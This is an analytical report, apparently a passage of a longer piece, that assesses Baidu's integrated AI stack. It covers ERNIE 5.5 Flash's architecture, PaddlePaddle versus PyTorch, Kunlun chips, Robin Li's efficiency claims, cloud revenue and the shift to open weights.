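Baidu wrote in its release post that "we designed the model and the training system together", and the attention layers are an example. Of the 43 layers, 37 compress every 128 tokens into one entry, so a context of a million tokens shrinks to about 7,800 entries plus a short window of recent text. Attention over so few entries takes little compute, and Baidu used some of the compute it saved for wider attention heads, the parallel units that each compare tokens in their own way. These have 512 dimensions, compared with 256 in the six layers that keep every token. Wider heads need more of a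 chip's small, fast memory, and Baidu wrote a new attention program, FlashMask-4, for large head sizes.

The experts also changed. Each token uses ten of 512 routed experts, plus one that every token shares. Sending a token's full list of 4,096 numbers to ten chips would move 40,960 numbers per layer, so the model first compresses the list to 2,048, which roughly halves both the traffic and the experts' arithmetic, according to *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 智东西.

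Baidu also replaced Adam with an optimizer called Muon. Adam updates each parameter separately, so a chip can work independently on any slice of a table of parameters. Muon calculates its update from the whole table, so chips that hold slices have to exchange data first. 凤凰网科技's *百度发布最新模型文心5.5 Flash Base* (2026) also reported that Baidu improved its distributed version of Muon to use communication and memory more efficiently, but neither outlet gave a measured speedup.

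ERNIE 5.5 Flash probably ran on PaddlePaddle too, but this is an inference. Neither outlet named the framework, and the introduction to Baidu's post refers only to "the training system". The best clue is FlashMask-4, which shares its name with the attention program that Baidu used to train ERNIE 5.0 on PaddlePaddle.

Baidu trained the model's last layer to predict an additional future token, which also speeds up serving. The same layer can draft several tokens ahead, and the full model then checks the draft in a single pass and keeps the tokens that match its own predictions. 智东西 reported that the model accepted more of these drafts than of drafts from a similarly trained add-on module, which is the more common arrangement.

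### Software and chips for outside users

Baidu provides two tools for ERNIE 4.5, both based on PaddlePaddle. *ERNIEKit* handles pre-training, fine-tuning and compression, and FastDeploy serves the finished model. Developers can also run and fine-tune ERNIE 4.5 without PaddlePaddle. The PyTorch weights, which Baidu labels "-PT" rather than "-Paddle", come with commands for running them in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source serving programs. NVIDIA's *ERNIE 4.5* gives recipes for fine-tuning the PyTorch versions in NVIDIA's own toolkit, including one that uses DeepEP.

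Baidu prioritized outside tools for ERNIE 5.5 Flash. On release day, Baidu's *ERNIE-5.5-Flash* collection contained a standard version and a BF16 version, neither labeled "-Paddle". Baidu supplied a plugin for vLLM and pointed users to instructions for SGLang. It then offered the Preview, the first version with post-training, through its Qianfan cloud platform, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). Baidu released the Preview's weights on 24 November, and 紫牛新闻's *2800 亿参数、140 亿激活，文心 5.5 Flash Preview 正式开源* (2026) again listed vLLM and SGLang for deployment. By contrast, when Baidu previewed ERNIE 5.0, the model was available only through its chatbot site and Qianfan, according to VentureBeat's *Baidu unveils proprietary ERNIE 5 beating GPT-5 performance on charts*.

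| Model | Weights | Ways to run it |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | Open, in PaddlePaddle and PyTorch versions | FastDeploy, vLLM, SGLang |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Closed | Baidu's chatbot site, Qianfan |
| ERNIE 5.1 | Closed | Baidu's sites and partner platforms |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash | Open, in standard and BF16 versions | vLLM, SGLang; Qianfan for the Preview |

PaddlePaddle matters more to users of Chinese chips. Baidu's quick-start guide for chips from its subsidiary Kunlunxin explains how to fine-tune the 300-billion-parameter model on the Kunlun P800, which has 96 gigabytes of memory. Adjusting all the parameters takes at least 112 cards, which have 10.8 terabytes of memory in total. The parameters, gradients and optimizer state need 4.8 terabytes, and intermediate results need some of the rest. LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains small additional tables, uses less memory because it avoids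 most of the gradients and optimizer state. It takes at least 16 cards.

Fine-tuning on P800s does not show that Baidu pre-trained ERNIE on them, because pre-training is a far larger job. The available evidence suggests that Baidu used Nvidia hardware for ERNIE 5.0, since the technical report refers to GPU nodes and the memory defragmentation described above relies on CUDA.

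## What have Baidu and Robin Li claimed for the integrated stack, and do the claims hold?

Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, has argued since 2023 that developing chips, framework, models and applications in house makes Baidu's AI faster to build and cheaper to run. Baidu has reasonable evidence that PaddlePaddle trains ERNIE efficiently, but it has published very little evidence that another framework would do worse. The fastest-growing part of its AI business is renting out computing power that also runs rival models.

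### Li's argument from 2023 to 2026

Li presented the stack's four layers at ERNIE Bot's launch on 16 March 2023. Baidu (2023) listed them in its press release as Kunlun chips, PaddlePaddle, ERNIE, and applications such as search and autonomous driving. The company argued that "the synergy between framework and model lowers costs", and gave the 4D hybrid parallelism used for ERNIE 3.0 Titan as an example.

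The chip layer was weaker than this list suggested. Liang and Lu report in *Baidu's ERNIE Bot reportedly turning to Nvidia's A800 GPUs* that Li acknowledged after the launch that Kunlun chips were suitable only for running finished models. The A800 is a version of the A100 that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules. On its May 2023 earnings call, Baidu listed cloud infrastructure instead of chips as the bottom layer, but kept PaddlePaddle as a separate layer (AllMind, *BIDU Q1 2023 Earnings Call*).

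In November 2023, Li told analysts that Baidu had launched ERNIE 4.0 earlier than it expected. He credited the four-layer stack and user feedback, according to Insider Monkey's *Baidu, Inc. (NASDAQ:BIDU) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). He did not give the launch date Baidu had expected or estimate how much time the stack had saved, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Li compared ERNIE 4.0 with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released seven months before Baidu's model.

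By February 2024, the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports. Robin Li said Baidu had enough chips to keep improving ERNIE for one or two years, and that its software would make up for less advanced chips after that. He saw room for innovation in "the application layer, the model layer and the framework layer", according to Insider Monkey's *Baidu, Inc. (NASDAQ:BIDU) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. TMTPost's Li Dan (2024), in *Baidu*, also quoted him calling this a "unique competitive advantage over our domestic peers".

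Better software can make up for some of the gap. Better use of the same chips could make a training run at 47% MFU, the figure Baidu later reported for ERNIE 4.5, at most 1/0.47 ≈ 2.1 times as fast. To overcome a larger gap, Baidu would need more chips or a model that requires less computation. The advantage over domestic peers is also doubtful, since Baidu later trained ERNIE 5.0 with a communication library from DeepSeek, one of those peers.

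In 2026 Baidu's lists of the stack's layers no longer included the framework. On the August earnings call, management named chips, cloud infrastructure, models and applications, according to IT之家's *百度 2026 Q2 业绩会实录* (2026). At the Baidu World conference on 12 November, Baidu grouped its announcements under a four-character slogan meaning "chip, cloud, model, agent", according to 新华网's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026). In an interview shown at the event and quoted in 李信马's *百度做AI，是“赶晚集”还是长期主义？* (2026), Li named the same layers as management had in August.

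Baidu still used PaddlePaddle for ERNIE 5.0 and for ERNIE 5.1's reinforcement learning. It may now count the framework as part of the cloud layer, but Li did not explain the change. His sales pitch has changed too. On the May 2026 call, he praised Kunlun chips for their "broad compatibility with different models and frameworks", according to MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026).

Li's speech at Baidu World was mainly about how companies should reorganize around AI. He compared firms that merely buy AI tools to factories that installed electric motors without redesigning the building. He promised more advanced general models and versions optimized for particular applications, according to 每日经济新闻's *百度发布两款文心应用模型* (2026). He also predicted in an interview that selling applications would one day be more profitable than selling tokens.

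### The efficiency figures of 2023 and 2024

Baidu and Li gave a series of multiples for ERNIE's speed and cost in the year after the launch:

| Date | Figure | Compared with | Baidu's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Inference cost down to one-tenth | Original ERNIE Bot | Four upgrades |
| May 2023 | Almost 10 times the queries per second, "normalized" | ERNIE Bot at launch in March | Better fit between PaddlePaddle, model and cloud |
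| June 2023 | ERNIE 3.5 trains twice as fast and answers 17 times as fast | ERNIE 3.0 | None |
| November 2023 | About 98% of training time "valid" | No baseline | Faster handling of GPU failures |
| February 2024 | ERNIE 3.5's inference cost down to about 1% | March 2023 version | Four-layer stack |
| April 2024 | 5.1 times the training throughput, 105 times the queries per second, inference cost down to 1% | A year earlier; March 2023 for cost | Joint optimization of PaddlePaddle and ERNIE |

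The 2023 figures come from JW Insights' *Pandaily* for April, AlphaStreet for May, TMTPost's Li Dan (2023) for June and Insider Monkey for November. Insider Monkey and TechNode (2024) reported the February 2024 figure, and Simply Wall St reposted the April figures. The explanation for April 2024 comes from BestHub's summary of a talk by Baidu's chief technology officer, Haifeng Wang. Baidu did not publish a test method for any of these figures. On the November 2023 call, Robin Li gave no multiple for ERNIE 4.0's speed or cost.

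Some of the figures probably describe the same improvement. If a server costs the same to run but answers 105 times as many queries, the cost per query falls to 1/105 of what it was, or just under 1%, and answering ten times as many would cut it to one-tenth. The two figures for April 2024 are therefore weaker evidence than two separate achievements would be.

The 98% figure is the share of time that training was making progress, not held up by failures or restarts. Baidu raised it to 98.8% by April 2024, which added less than 1% to the useful time. The figure doesn't measure MFU, because a run can have almost no interruptions and still use its chips inefficiently.

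A cost reduction measured against a company's own earlier model also combines many changes. As an invented example, suppose the new model has a quarter of the old one's parameters, which makes it four times as cheap to run. Storing them in 8 bits instead of 16 might halve the cost, processing more requests together might cut it by another factor of four, and newer chips might cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Together these changes reduce the cost by a factor of 4 × 2 × 4 × 1.5 = 48, so the framework would only have to contribute a factor of about two to reach 100. Baidu has not published the real numbers.

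The baseline also matters, because engineers can usually find large savings in a new service that they launched in a hurry. Baidu used the first public version of ERNIE Bot, from when the service was still open only to invited users.

OpenAI achieved similar reductions with PyTorch, which it made its standard framework in 2020. In March 2023 it announced that it had cut the cost of running ChatGPT by 90% in about three months. Its text-davinci-003 model cost $20 per million tokens in 2022. GPT-4o mini, a more capable model released in July 2024, cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, which is 99% and 97% less. The comparison is inexact because prices are not costs and the models differ, but it shows that a fall of around 99% does not require PaddlePaddle. *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up* (Lim, 2025) reports that Li himself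 acknowledged in February 2025 that inference costs were dropping rapidly.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Baidu tends to present the stack's benefits as a single advantage, but it is making at least three claims:

| Claim | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| PaddlePaddle trains ERNIE efficiently | 47% MFU for ERNIE 4.5; about 98% valid training time | Measurements by outsiders |
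| It does so better than another framework would | FlashMask's speed against PyTorch and Megatron tools | The same model and chips tested in both frameworks |
| Owning both gives Baidu better or cheaper products | Prices, rankings and cloud revenue | A way to separate the stack's effect from other causes |

The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, although nearly all of it comes from Baidu. The same evidence does not support the second claim. For example, the Titan experiment on Ascend chips compared one PaddlePaddle layout with another.

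Baidu could compare the speed of frameworks by running a few hundred training steps on a smaller model, and its cloud division has published tests of roughly this kind for another framework. Baidu could fairly object that no company would train a flagship model twice just to compare frameworks, but a speed comparison doesn't require that.

Prices are weak evidence for the third claim. At busy times, Baidu charges 2 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview. It charges half as much at quiet times, and launched the model with a further 50% discount. 雷峰网's *低调追赶的文心，一口气打出了快、省、开源三张牌* (2026) attributed the low price to the model's design, mainly its few active parameters and the 4-bit storage of its experts. Other companies can now serve the same open weights without PaddlePaddle.

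### LoongForge and PaddlePaddle's users

In April 2026, Baidu's own cloud division announced LoongForge, a training framework based on PyTorch rather than PaddlePaddle. Baidu Baige's *Announcing LoongForge* describes it as having "Megatron as the core engine", and Megatron is Nvidia's training software, which runs on PyTorch. The division added support for Kunlun chips through a plugin, so the same training code can switch between Nvidia and Kunlun hardware with one setting.

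Baidu Baige reported these gains over "community" frameworks, which it did not name in its table, using each framework's best working configuration on the same hardware:

- 16% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, with sequences of 32,000 tokens.
- 45% for a version of that model that also handles images.
- 480% for DeepSeek V3.2. The announcement also calls this a 4.8-fold improvement, but a 480% gain would be 5.8-fold.

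These comparisons are more useful than the multiples from 2023 and 2024 because the hardware and the model stay the same. But they show what Baidu's engineers can do with PyTorch, not PaddlePaddle. The cloud division also used PyTorch to train Qianfan-VL, a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters, on more than 5,000 Kunlun P800 chips. Baidu therefore does not need PaddlePaddle to train large models on its own chips.

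This does not mean that PaddlePaddle is slower, because cloud customers mostly bring models written for PyTorch, and Baidu has to support those models to win their business. LoongForge supports more than 20 model families, including ERNIE. Still, if PaddlePaddle were much faster, Baidu would probably use it for its own Qianfan-VL models too.

Baidu also cites figures for PaddlePaddle's popularity, but they do not show how many people still use the framework. In April 2024 it counted 12.95 million developers, 244,000 enterprises and 895,000 models, according to BestHub. Even if a different person had created each model, only 7% of the developers would have created one, so the total probably includes many people who only signed up or took a course. GitHub stars, which users add to bookmark a project, are a rough independent measure. In 2025 PyTorch's main code page had about four times as many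 stars as PaddlePaddle's. Stars measure interest more than use and may undercount Chinese developers, but they do not suggest that PaddlePaddle is close to PyTorch worldwide.

### How ERNIE compares with its rivals

ERNIE Bot's launch disappointed investors. Li relied on slides and pre-recorded video (Feng and Pan, *Baidu unveils China’s answer to ChatGPT with no live preview*), and Baidu lost $3 billion in market value (Taylor, *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut*, 2023). In October, Li demonstrated ERNIE 4.0 live and told the audience it was "not inferior in any respect to GPT-4" (Bloomberg, *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT*, 2023).

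Baidu did win some important customers. Samsung used ERNIE in its Galaxy S24 phones, as Li told analysts in February 2024. A year later, Lim cited a report by The Information that Apple had struggled to make Baidu's model work on iPhones and was considering Alibaba's instead.

ERNIE 5.1 did better on LMArena, an independent ranking in which people choose between two anonymous answers. Li reported in May 2026 that the model ranked first among Chinese models for text. He also said that it led Chinese models on the search leaderboard, where it was fourth overall, but it was the only Chinese model on that list.

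These results did not restore ERNIE's reputation. *转向B端、启用孙天祥，百度AI还剩几张底牌？* (任, 2026) reported in July that people seldom mentioned ERNIE when comparing Chinese models. In August, Baidu's management admitted to missteps and said it was confident of returning ERNIE to the top tier, which TechNode noted was a target Baidu had not met. Management's remedies included reorganizing and hiring, and Baidu had brought in Sun Tianxiang, who led the development of the early Chinese chatbot MOSS, to run its foundation model department. These remedies suggest that Baidu saw PaddlePaddle as neither the main obstacle nor a sufficient advantage.

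ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, released under Sun in November, came first on two of eight benchmarks and second on four, among the models Baidu chose for comparison. 雷峰网 cautioned that some of the scores came from the developers themselves.

Few people use ERNIE heavily. 李信马 cited September 2026 figures from QuestMobile, a Chinese data company, showing that ByteDance's Doubao chatbot had 419 million monthly users, Alibaba's Qwen had 158 million and DeepSeek had 123 million. The average Doubao user opened it 72 times a month, while ERNIE's users averaged fewer than 20. Popularity depends on marketing and design as well as the model, but Baidu's stack has not given the company a lasting lead among consumers.

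### Baidu's best reply

The strongest case for PaddlePaddle is that it gives Baidu some independence, though most of that independence seems to come from having the chips and the engineers to write software for them. Baidu's engineers can change any part of PaddlePaddle when a new chip or model requires it, as they did for Titan on Huawei's chips. This could be valuable even if PaddlePaddle is no faster than PyTorch, because US export rules may cut off more of the chips that most AI software is designed for. But PyTorch is open source, and LoongForge shows that Baidu can adapt PyTorch-based software to Kunlun too.

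Li has stronger evidence for the chips than he did in 2023, when he considered them unsuitable for training. In May 2026 he said Baidu had deployed a cluster of more than 30,000 of them. Baidu also has examples of its models and chips working well together. *百度要建AI新工厂* (魏 and 鲁, 2026) reports that a sparse attention method Baidu designed alongside Kunlun cut an application model's inference cost by more than 30%. An automated research system called ERNIE Evolve spent about 168 hours optimizing ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview on the Kunlun P800, and made generation 6.2 times as fast in a setting that prioritizes quick responses. Both gains are relative to Baidu's own baselines, and neither result isolates PaddlePaddle's contribution.

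Cloud revenue is the best commercial evidence. In the third quarter of 2026, Baidu's AI cloud infrastructure brought in 8.2 billion yuan, 94% more than a year earlier, and revenue from renting out GPUs and similar chips rose 191%, according to 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026). Li said that Baidu's long-term investment in the full stack was turning into substantial growth (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026).

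Baidu's AI revenue has grown, but the growth is mostly evidence for the chip and cloud layers of the stack. Kunlun chips and Baidu's Qianfan platform also run models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, so customers can use Baidu's infrastructure without using ERNIE. Revenue from AI applications, which a better or cheaper ERNIE should help most, was flat at 2.6 billion yuan, and revenue from AI-based marketing services fell by 15% to 2.4 billion. 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026) calculates that cloud infrastructure revenue grew by 4.0 billion yuan over the year, while Baidu's total AI revenue grew by only 3.6 billion. Advertising revenue fell by 22%, and Baidu's Hong Kong shares reached a record low the day after the results.

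### From closed models to open weights

Li long argued that closed models were the only commercially viable option, according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). That position suited an integrated stack, since customers who wanted ERNIE had to get it from Baidu. Baidu began to change course in mid-2025, when it released ERNIE 4.5's weights. It kept ERNIE 5.0 and 5.1 closed, then open-sourced ERNIE 5.5 Flash. ChinaTechNews reported that industry observers saw the 5.5 release as a response to competition from open models such as DeepSeek's.

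Baidu can still earn money from open models by hosting them and by selling the chips they run on. It can no longer count on ERNIE to bring customers to the rest of its stack, because another company can download ERNIE 5.5 Flash and serve it on its own hardware. The release also lets outsiders test one part of Li's argument by comparing the cost of serving the model on Baidu's platform and elsewhere, although they cannot work out from the weights how much Baidu spent on training or how much PaddlePaddle saved.
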